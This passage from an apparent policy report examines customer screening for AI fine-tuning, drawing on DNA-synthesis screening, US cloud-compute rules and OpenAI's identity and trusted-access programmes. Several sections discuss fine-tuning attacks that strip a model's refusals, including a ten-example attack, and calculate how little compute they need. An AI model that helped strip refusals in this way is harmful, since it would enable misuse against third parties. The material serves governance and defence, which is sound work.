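But the experiments measured only whether firms complied with a rule in the first exchange of emails. They may have understated how well firms screen customers, since a firm that said it needed no documents might have asked for some before completing the sale. They may also have overstated it, since a firm that asked for a certified passport might have accepted a bad forgery. We don't know which error is larger.

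The risky customers were also deliberately obvious. A real terrorist financier would be unlikely to mention the charities and the secrecy in the same email, and he might claim to be Norwegian. Firms' failure to react to such blatant warning signs is damning, but a firm that responded correctly to all of them could still miss a competent criminal.

The amount of harm that a screen prevents depends on several things that test customers can't reveal:

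harm prevented = malicious applicants × share stopped × share who then give up × harm each would have done

Suppose 20 malicious people apply to fine-tune a model and the screen stops 60% of them, or 12. If 9 of the 12 get an equally good model elsewhere, the screen has prevented 3 attacks, and if all 12 do, it has prevented none. An experiment with invented customers would give the same 60% in both cases. It would also not count anyone the screen deterred from applying.

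Such tests are still worth running for an AI developer, because a screen that stops nobody can't prevent much harm. The developer could hire outsiders to apply with invented projects and backgrounds. Some of these invented applicants should be honest but unusual, such as a student without a company or a charity in a poor country. If the screen rejects 30% of the invented attackers and 28% of the invented honest customers, it is rejecting people almost at random. Findley and colleagues' baseline consultants served a similar purpose by making it possible to tell cautious firms from firms that rarely answer email.

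### How DNA suppliers screen customers

Companies that make DNA to order are a closer comparison for fine-tuning than banks are, because they have to judge the product as well as the buyer. A laboratory submits a genetic sequence online, and the supplier makes the DNA and mails it. Most orders are harmless, but a few could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

Screening therefore covers both the order and the customer. Software compares each order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, the supplier must also decide whether the customer is who they say they are and has a legitimate use for the material. For example, it might confirm that a university employs the applicant, check whether the order fits their research, and ask the university's biosafety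 officer about the project.

A DNA supplier can use the sequence to decide which customers to question, and knowing the customer's work helps explain the order. A fine-tuning provider can use the training data and the customer's stated purpose together in the same way. If a dental practice says it wants a model that answers patients' questions but uploads thousands of examples of computer code, the provider has a reason to ask why, even if no single example looks harmful.

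In published test orders, many suppliers shipped material that screening should have stopped. One funder, Sentinel Bio, wants 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030, and more than 80% to screen both orders and customers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) add that legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily, and that outsiders shouldn't be able to work out which suppliers are weakest. This last aim limits how much testers can publish. Findley and colleagues also kept the firms in their study anonymous, but they did so to protect the firms from punishment.

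### American rules from 2024 to 2026

The US government has used its research budget to push suppliers into screening. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded researchers were told to buy from suppliers that screened, but the framework largely relied on suppliers' own statements that they did. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement. The White House issued the new framework on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

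A new US policy requires anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test screening software and suppliers with mock attacks, in effect making experiments like *Global Shell Games* a routine part of supervision.

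Buyers also face penalties. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will therefore have a strong reason to supervise their staff, which relieves the supplier of some of the work.

The policy's main weakness is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It governs how grant-holders spend public money, and most of them were already unlikely to be dangerous. It affects a malicious private buyer only if suppliers decide to screen everybody, perhaps because running two systems is more trouble than running one. A rule that federal contractors must buy fine-tuning from providers that screen would have the same weakness.

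Scientists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the new rules, welcomed the policy but pointed out other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screening system hasn't approved, but the policy only encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back machines already in use. AI developers have a similar problem with models that people have already downloaded.

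The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would go further. It would apply to every company that sells people in the United States synthetic DNA or the machines that make it, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules requiring sellers to verify "the identity and legitimacy of customers". Auditors would test sellers at random intervals, and a seller that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem.

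The bill also tries to protect honest customers. Sellers could offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with a good record, and they wouldn't have to screen customers who buy clearly harmless products. The maximum penalty would be $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. These amounts are far below the largest bank fines, so sellers would have less reason than banks to refuse every uncertain customer. However, faster reviews for universities could leave independent researchers and new companies waiting longer.

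Several large sellers, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, endorsed the bill, according to Senator Cotton's office. They have a commercial reason to support it. Many leading American firms already meet its standards, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), and a law would impose the same costs on their competitors. Industry support makes a law more likely to pass, but Hopkins (2026) warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. She also suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. As of mid-November 2026, neither this bill nor a similar one in the House had become law.

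### What DNA screening costs

Who will pay for the new policy is clearer than how much they will pay. Suppliers need software and trained staff to screen orders, and those that screen have had to compete with suppliers that save money by not screening. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety officers. NIST has to build the testing system quickly, but NTI points out that NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide.

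The two-part design should keep a supplier's own costs down. Suppose a hypothetical supplier receives 100,000 orders a year and its software flags 1% of them. If an employee paid $60 an hour spends two hours on each flagged order, the reviews cost $120,000 a year, or $1.20 per order. Giving every order the same review would cost $12 million a year.

Fine-tuning providers would save less by copying this design, because training data indicates danger less reliably than a DNA sequence does. Egler and colleagues' AI auditor missed most malicious jobs when it could read only the data, so a provider that questioned only customers with suspicious-looking data would never question most of the malicious ones. The provider would also need to use other signs to choose whom to question, such as how capable the model is and how much control over its training the customer wants.

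## Cloud computing: from the 2024 identity proposal to the November 2026 rule

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so a government can find out who is training large models by making those companies identify their customers. The US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers in January 2024 but appears never to have finalized them. In November 2026 it instead restricted the supply of AI chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks however little a foreign customer rented, but it would have required reports on AI training only above a threshold amount of computing. The 2026 rule also depends on the amount of computing, and fine-tuning needs far less than such thresholds.

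### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies check the developers who rent their chips, under the oversight of the Commerce Department. A company would have to check a customer once that customer's total computing reached a threshold, which they suggested setting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold, and their developers could afford to comply.

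Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already have the data to apply such a threshold. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days. Each can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the customer has used no more than:

1,000 chips × 2.6 million seconds × 10^15 operations per second = 2.6 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so this customer is 13% of the way there. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at points such as 50% and 80%, and wanted access cut off if a customer reached the threshold without being checked. They expected few borderline cases because most customers use either a tiny fraction of the threshold amount or far more.

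A customer near the threshold would provide its registration papers, an outline of what the computing was for, and the names of its directors and of anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25%. The cloud company would verify these details and report any customer that matched an official high-risk profile. Some of the suggested criteria are fairly specific, such as being on a sanctions list. Others, such as network traffic from a country of concern or a director affiliated with a research institute there, would flag many honest companies. That may be tolerable when a cloud company has a dozen such customers and can investigate each one by hand, but a fine-tuning service with thousands of small customers can't do that.

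Some developers would try to stay under the threshold by splitting a training run between cloud companies, much as bank customers split cash deposits. To catch them, cloud companies would have to compare customer lists, which could breach competition law. Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the customers two companies share without revealing the rest. They also hoped that a new federal register of company owners would reduce the problem of shell companies, but FinCEN has now permanently exempted American companies from it.

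Egan and Heim accepted that their scheme would miss dangerous models that need little computing power, including some that raise concerns about biochemical weapons. They argued that a threshold low enough to catch every such model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. But they suggested a second, lighter tier, in which cloud companies would identify all their customers and reserve full due diligence for the largest.

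### What a cloud company can see

Identifying a customer is easier than finding out what the customer is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four jobs that cloud companies could do for a government: secure models against theft, keep records of who used how much computing, verify what customers say, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper concludes that billing and hardware data would probably let a cloud company tell whether a customer was training a model or running one, and how much computing it used. The company would need direct access to the customer's code and data to learn what data the customer was training on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. "Confidential computing" might one day allow customers to prove such facts without revealing anything else, but it needs more research.

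This matters more for fine-tuning than for large training runs. A government may want to know about a $50 million run regardless of its data. A small fine-tuning job is worrying only because of its data or purpose, which a company renting out bare chips normally can't see.

The seller of hosted fine-tuning can see the data, but Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. Hosted fine-tuning is probably one of these services, since the customer chooses from the seller's models and never controls the hardware. Heim and colleagues noted that the same methods could still help governments that wanted to regulate these services.

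They were also concerned that customers might disguise one kind of work as another. Developers might move to countries with looser rules, so they thought the scheme would need support from many governments. They also noted that several leading AI developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do, so some cloud companies would be checking themselves or a business partner.

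### The January 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's proposal grew out of two executive orders. In January 2021, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign account holders. The concern was that foreign hackers could rent an American server, use it to attack American targets, and abandon it before investigators identified them. Under Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, according to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained highly capable AI models.

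Commerce published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. The first part would have required each American cloud company to have a written customer identification programme. The company would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and network addresses, and verify the customer's identity. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed and certify its programme to Commerce every year. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to run their own programmes. Commerce could exempt a company that had a good enough system for deterring abuse, and could order restrictions on accounts from particular countries or people.

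These identity checks would have applied to rentals of any size, so a foreign student renting one server for an afternoon would have needed one. American customers were exempt, but cloud companies would still have had to verify that a customer was American before skipping the check, because a foreign hacker could give a false US address.

The second part did depend on size. A cloud company would have had to tell Commerce, generally within 15 days, about any transaction in which a foreign customer trained or could train a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and described the training run, including the estimated number of operations. Commerce planned to set the technical criteria separately. Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4.

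A foreigner who rented American chips to remove the refusals from an open-weight model would therefore have had to give a name, but the cloud company would not have had to report the training. Hosted fine-tuning bought from an AI developer might have been exempt from both the identity check and the reporting requirement, because the 2021 order covered services that let customers run software they chose, and a fine-tuning service generally runs only the seller's software.

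### The industry's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group for web hosts and similar businesses, criticized the proposal. One industry complaint was that rules written with Amazon and Microsoft in mind would also have applied to small hosting companies that had never rented out an AI chip. A foreign customer with a $5-a-month server brings in $60 a year. If checking and recording that customer's identity costs $15, the host spends a quarter of the first year's revenue on it.

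Companies also feared losing foreign customers to competitors abroad who asked for no documents. This objection is stronger for ordinary servers, which anyone can rent in dozens of countries, than for the most advanced AI chips, because American companies design most of those chips and the US government controls their export. Privacy was a third concern, because the proposal would have created new stores of identity data for thieves to target.

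Critics also doubted that the checks would stop serious offenders, who could use stolen identities or American front companies. The experiments with invented customers support this doubt. But the payment details and network addresses could have helped investigators after an attack, even if the name on the account was false.

### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce had issued no final rule when Trump returned to office. On 20 January 2025 he revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect reports on AI training. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the identity checks kept their legal basis.

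The November 2026 rule does not seem to have resolved the status of the 2024 proposal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the rule's main changes, and the proposal is not among them. The two also rest on different laws, since the proposal used emergency powers against foreign hackers and the 2026 rule amends the export regulations. The proposal is best described as dormant because Commerce appears neither to have adopted nor replaced it, and the order that required its AI provisions is no longer in force.

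### From shipping chips to renting them

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated this view in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

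The Biden administration's last attempt at a broader system, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have set up worldwide licensing tiers for advanced chips and controlled the export of some models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

A January 2026 Commerce rule requires Chinese buyers of certain licensed chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from reaching the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must also examine each shipment before it leaves the United States. The American government will find it much harder to confirm how carefully a Chinese company screens its users than to have a laboratory confirm what a chip is.

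The November rule, which addresses rented chips directly, took effect on 19 November 2026, and Commerce is taking comments until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

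The new control still regulates the movement of chips. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to certain customers. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

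According to Morrison Foerster, a change of use that takes Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips are bought also requires a licence, even if the present holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The firm calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of these older arrangements "contestable".

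### How many chips the threshold allows

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can work. Commerce brought it into the chip controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In simplified form:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × number of bits in each operation

The second factor makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second can often perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is 16,000 either way. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published speeds.

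| Nvidia chip | Year announced | Peak 16-bit operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips that make up 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 trillion | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 trillion | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 2,250 trillion | about 36,000 | about 330 |

At eight chips per server, the threshold is about 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers, which is a small installation for a company that trains frontier models. The number of servers needed to reach the threshold will fall as chips get faster, unless Commerce raises the limit.

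The 2026 threshold measures the computing capacity available to a customer, while Biden's 10^26 reporting threshold measured the total operations performed in one training run. Chips in real training runs often reach around 40% of their peak speed. At that rate, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The new rule therefore covers much smaller computing projects than Biden's did, but it applies only to customers headquartered in certain countries, so an American or Indian company can rent any amount without triggering it.

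Commerce also approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon, 2026). The rule's licence requirement for rented chips starts at less than a thousandth of that number.

### Finding a customer's parent company

A data centre operator that wants new chips now has good reason to identify each large customer's ultimate parent and learn where both companies are headquartered. It also needs to know whether the customer is acting for somebody else, since the control covers computing provided "to or for" the listed companies. If a Beijing group buys a Singaporean customer, the customer's status changes even though its name, staff and work stay the same.

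Consider a hypothetical data centre in Malaysia that rents out H100s. A Singaporean company with a parent in Shanghai rents 400, and a Hong Kong company rents 300. Together they account for:

700 × 15,800 = 11.1 million TPP

The data centre is just under the threshold. A Malaysian company rents another 200 and quietly passes them on to a firm in Beijing, bringing the true total to 14.2 million. The data centre's records still show 11.1 million, unless it has asked the Malaysian company whom it serves. Choosing not to ask doesn't protect it, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts.

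The example assumes that the threshold applies to all such customers together. Morrison Foerster's description of the rule suggests this, but Wiley's refers to "an entity", which could suggest a separate limit for each customer. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on how the total is calculated. The rule also counts "linked data centers" that share work over a network as one system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by putting 500 chips in each of four connected buildings.

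At least one hidden customer of this kind has been reported. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. A check that stopped at the company named on the contract would have identified Speedmatrix but not Alibaba.

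Ownership records can also mislead. Kenyon describes a CBS News report that Nvidia sold its most advanced chips to companies that were American-owned on paper but under Chinese control. A parent-company test works when control comes from shareholdings, but less well when it comes from a loan, a contract or a friendly nominee. Egan and Heim's broader question of who exercises "substantial control" would be more useful in those cases, though it is much harder to answer.

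Commerce has already had trouble introducing one ownership test. In 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the change until at least 9 November 2026. Such a test requires exporters to trace the owners of customers who are not on any list themselves. An AI developer would have to do the same to keep a blacklisted company's subsidiaries out of its fine-tuning service.

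### The first responses

Companies have begun to react in ways that resemble de-risking by banks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, collects reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects. Some delay was inevitable, because the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. But the delays also affect customers that didn't create the risk, such as a Malaysian university waiting for its servers.

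According to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026), the cloud company Bitdeer blocked network addresses in the arms-embargoed countries and tightened its KYC reviews for all customers. A network address shows roughly where a connection comes from, not where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. The block therefore stops a French engineer working from a hotel in Shanghai but not the Singaporean subsidiary of a Shanghai company. Anyone can also hide their location by routing traffic through another country. The KYC reviews may be better at identifying these customers.

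Chinese companies also have alternatives. Nanos and colleagues point out that they can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They can also smuggle chips. The same analysts estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be around a million chips, at about 1.5 kilowatts each including a share of the server and cooling. The estimate relies partly on private data, and the public trade statistics that support it mix AI servers with ordinary ones. Even if it is several times too high, the number of smuggled chips would far exceed the number the rule allows any one data centre to rent out freely.

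### Why compute thresholds miss fine-tuning

A simple formula gives the computing needed to train a model on text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data, counted again each time training passes over them. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each weight takes part in per token, with about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when training works out how to correct it.

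Take a model with 70 billion parameters and a customer with 10 million tokens, which is about 75 long novels:

6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

The 10^26 threshold is 24 million times higher. LoRA would need even less computing, because it doesn't calculate corrections for the original weights. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs more, because the model has to generate answers before it can be trained on them. But even if it took ten times as much computing, the threshold would still be more than two million times higher.

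The attacks in the 2023 experiments were even smaller. If each of Qi and colleagues' ten harmful examples had 300 tokens and training passed over them five times, fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 6 × 10^14 operations. The table compares these jobs with the thresholds.

| Threshold or job | Operations | Compared with the 70-billion-parameter tuning job |
|---|---|---|
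| Interim reporting line in Biden's 2023 order | 10^26 | 24 million times as many |
| GPT-4's training, Egan and Heim's suggested starting point | about 2 × 10^25 | about 5 million times as many |
| One month's work by 760 H100s, the 2026 threshold | about 8 × 10^23 | about 190,000 times as many |
| Tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | the same |
| Tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on ten harmful examples | about 6 × 10^14 | about one seven-thousandth as many |

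At 40% of its peak speed, a single H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. It would finish the 70-billion-parameter job in just under three hours, although in practice a company would spread a model that size over several chips. At $3 an hour, renting the chip would cost about $9. The ten-example job would take less than two seconds. A Chinese company with 750 H100s, safely under the 2026 threshold, could run about 6,000 of the larger jobs a day.

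Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A threshold of 10^18 operations could catch the 70-billion-parameter job, but a single H100 performs that many in about 42 minutes. Cloud companies would have to investigate nearly everyone who rented an AI chip for an hour, including students doing coursework, and would still miss the ten-example attack.

A relative threshold would fail too. Suppose a rule covered anyone who modified a model using at least 1% of the computing used to train it. If the developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the original training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold would be 6.3 × 10^22. The tuning job is 15,000 times smaller. Fine-tuning takes so little computing because the customer starts with a model that the developer has already trained.

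A rule could instead add the computing used to train the model to the customer's total. Every fine-tuning job on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would then exceed the threshold, however small the job. This would identify the models that matter most, but it couldn't distinguish between a dentist and a malware author who both wanted to tune the same model. The rule would in effect govern access to models, using computing only to decide which models it covered.

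The 2024 identity checks, which had no threshold, may be the most useful part of the American proposals for fine-tuning on rented chips. They would have left a record of every foreign customer who rented an American server, including those whose jobs cost $9. The checks would not have covered Americans, and cloud companies would not have learned from them what anyone was training. But after an attack, an investigator who had traced a tuned model to a particular server could have asked the cloud company who rented it.

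## OpenAI models: identity checks, trusted access and the end of self-serve fine-tuning

Unlike a company that only rents out chips, OpenAI can see what its customers are training, and since April 2025 it has required some of them to prove who they are. Its strictest checks cover cybersecurity and biology, where approved customers get models that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to every paying developer in 2024 and is now closing the fine-tuning service to everyone.

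### Verified Organization

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced "Verified Organization", a status developers needed to use some of its advanced models in their own software. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use, Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. According to a developer's forum post, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, OpenAI required a payment method, then sent applicants to Persona, an outside company that compares a photo of a government document with a selfie. Each document could verify one organisation every 90 days.

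The access customers lost by not verifying depended on how much they had spent. OpenAI sorts developers into five usage tiers based on how much they have paid. According to the same thread, unverified customers in the bottom three tiers couldn't use the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini at all, while those in the top two could use them without some features. OpenAI soon withheld a new image model from unverified customers as well.

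In another thread, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, OpenAI's support staff explained that an organisation with a valid document could still fail verification if it tripped an "integrity flag". They added that some high-spending customers could use o3 without verifying if OpenAI had put them in a "trust group", based on factors such as account age and billing record. The process therefore combined an identity check with a risk rating, and customers who failed couldn't tell which of the two was the cause.

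OpenAI has since added checks on companies. Under the October 2026 rules in its *API Organization Verification*, a customer may have to verify a business, a person or both. A business gives its registered name and address, gives a tax or registration number if asked, and describes its activities or its intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and run a risk screening. A person photographs an original government document and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI accepts residence permits and work permits as well as passports, so a refugee with current papers could pass. It rejects expired documents, student cards, scans and digital ID cards.

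One person can now verify only one account or organisation, and the October rules mention no 90-day reset. This makes it harder for a banned customer to return, but it also means that a consultant who manages accounts for three clients will need a different person to verify each one.

OpenAI's staff can't override a result and won't explain a specific decision. In 2025 they said they could make exceptions in rare cases. Some applicants can try again or appeal, and OpenAI tells them so in its notice. A refused customer keeps any access they already had, so a refusal usually does less damage than a bank closing an account.

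OpenAI publishes a list of common causes of failure, but applicants have to guess which one applies to them. Withholding the reason makes sense for risk flags, because a malicious applicant who knew which signal was flagged could change it next time, but it makes much less sense for a blurred photo.

### What developers complained about

In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a top-tier customer wrote that Persona had confirmed his document on 8 August 2025, but that OpenAI still refused him access without giving a reason or allowing a second attempt. Either an integrity flag or a software fault would explain this. In the o3 thread, another customer had sent OpenAI incorporation papers and several identity documents, and blamed the rejections on having aged 12 years. OpenAI's staff replied that the company had approved the organisation on 11 August.

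Someone else had verified a personal account and then couldn't verify the business that needed access. Support advised using another ID or waiting 90 days. Several people reported that their verification link had expired and that the button for a new one kept returning the old one. OpenAI said it was looking into the problem. Others objected to giving their face scans to an outside company.

These anecdotes don't show how often the system fails. Developers who verified in two minutes had little reason to post about it, and OpenAI may have been right to refuse some of the people who complained. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how many applicants it refuses and how many of them pass on a later attempt.

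### Fewer refusals for approved defenders

In cybersecurity, a request alone often doesn't reveal the customer's purpose, because defenders write the same attack code as criminals to test whether a fix works. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme with automated identity checks, in February 2026 and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

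OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what approval changed. A user asked for code to exploit a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused by default. For an approved defender, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, built the live attack and tested it on the practice server.

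OpenAI said it had trained this first cyber model mainly to be more permissive, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A malicious fine-tuning customer tries to do much the same thing, but here OpenAI decides which refusals to remove and who gets the resulting model. The programme also lets honest security researchers get fewer refusals without fine-tuning a model themselves. A provider that offers this option has more reason to question a fine-tuning job that removes refusals.

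OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. The table gives its tiers as OpenAI described them at the end of November 2026.

| Access | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
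| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber, reached only from approved network addresses when used through the API |

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they want to do. OpenAI considers this alongside their identity, the risks, and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. The wider-benefit criterion probably favours big security firms over unknown researchers, although individuals can still get Blue.

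Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device for signing in. OpenAI also turns off password sign-in for them. The sign-in requirements protect against theft of an approved account, which an identity check wouldn't prevent. However, members who lose every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose their accounts.

After approval, someone must still turn on the reduced refusals, and organisations can limit them to particular staff and projects. Customers may not build them into products for outsiders. OpenAI monitors for misuse and continues to block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. It warns approved users that its safety systems can also slow a risky request or send it to a different model. Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain must set up a separate form of safety processing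 before using GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

OpenAI's terms for organisations put much of the remaining risk on the customer. The customer guarantees that its answers are true and must report any material change. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If use of the approved accounts breaks the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A large security company can absorb or insure against that risk more easily than a two-person consultancy.

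OpenAI says in the application form that it doesn't expect these measures to stop all misuse. Permission is especially hard to check, because a customer who asks to test a server may not own it. OpenAI has said that to widen access responsibly, it needs to be more confident about who is using the model, what they are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed the affected people from Blue. It apologised, but they had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of readmission.

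### Access for biology

In biology, OpenAI grants access to institutions through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* and offers no individual route like Daybreak Blue. The program is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, and they apply through their account representative. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, which could help both medicine and weapons development. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation and monitors closely for abuse.

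Organisations can also apply for access to OpenAI's general-purpose models through a public form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose consistent with their institution's mission. Questions about viral proteins would fit a vaccine company's mission, but an advertising agency would need to explain why it was asking them. This process checks legitimacy more fully than Verified Organization does, and it resembles the questions DNA suppliers ask.

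The form also includes questions about insider risk, covering channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. These commitments are useful because a university may notice a troubled employee long before OpenAI notices odd requests from that person. A four-person start-up will find them harder to meet. OpenAI also relies largely on the customer's word that the controls exist.

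OpenAI also has a family of specialised biology models, which *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* divides into two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation in Discovery needs another review before it can move to Research.

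OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, even though Research has the stronger model. Banks, by contrast, generally watch their riskier customers and products more closely. OpenAI's arrangement makes sense if the extra review is good at excluding dangerous customers. Close monitoring could also obstruct legitimate work on pathogens. But if the review admits a malicious organisation, OpenAI is less likely to catch the mistake later.

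Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in June 2026, and that those without an enterprise account could use an OpenAI-managed workspace. Laboratories at American universities can now apply by a separate route, through their lead researcher, but it doesn't give their own software access to the model. Biologists without an institution can't use either route.

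All these programmes govern the use of models that OpenAI has already trained. OpenAI does not describe any tier that lets vetted customers fine-tune its recent models.

### The closure of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI began selling self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023, and by its count thousands of organisations have used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. A year later, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced the service for its leading general model, open to developers on every paid tier. The announcement described automated safety tests of the tuned models and monitoring of their use, but no check on the customer beyond a paid account.

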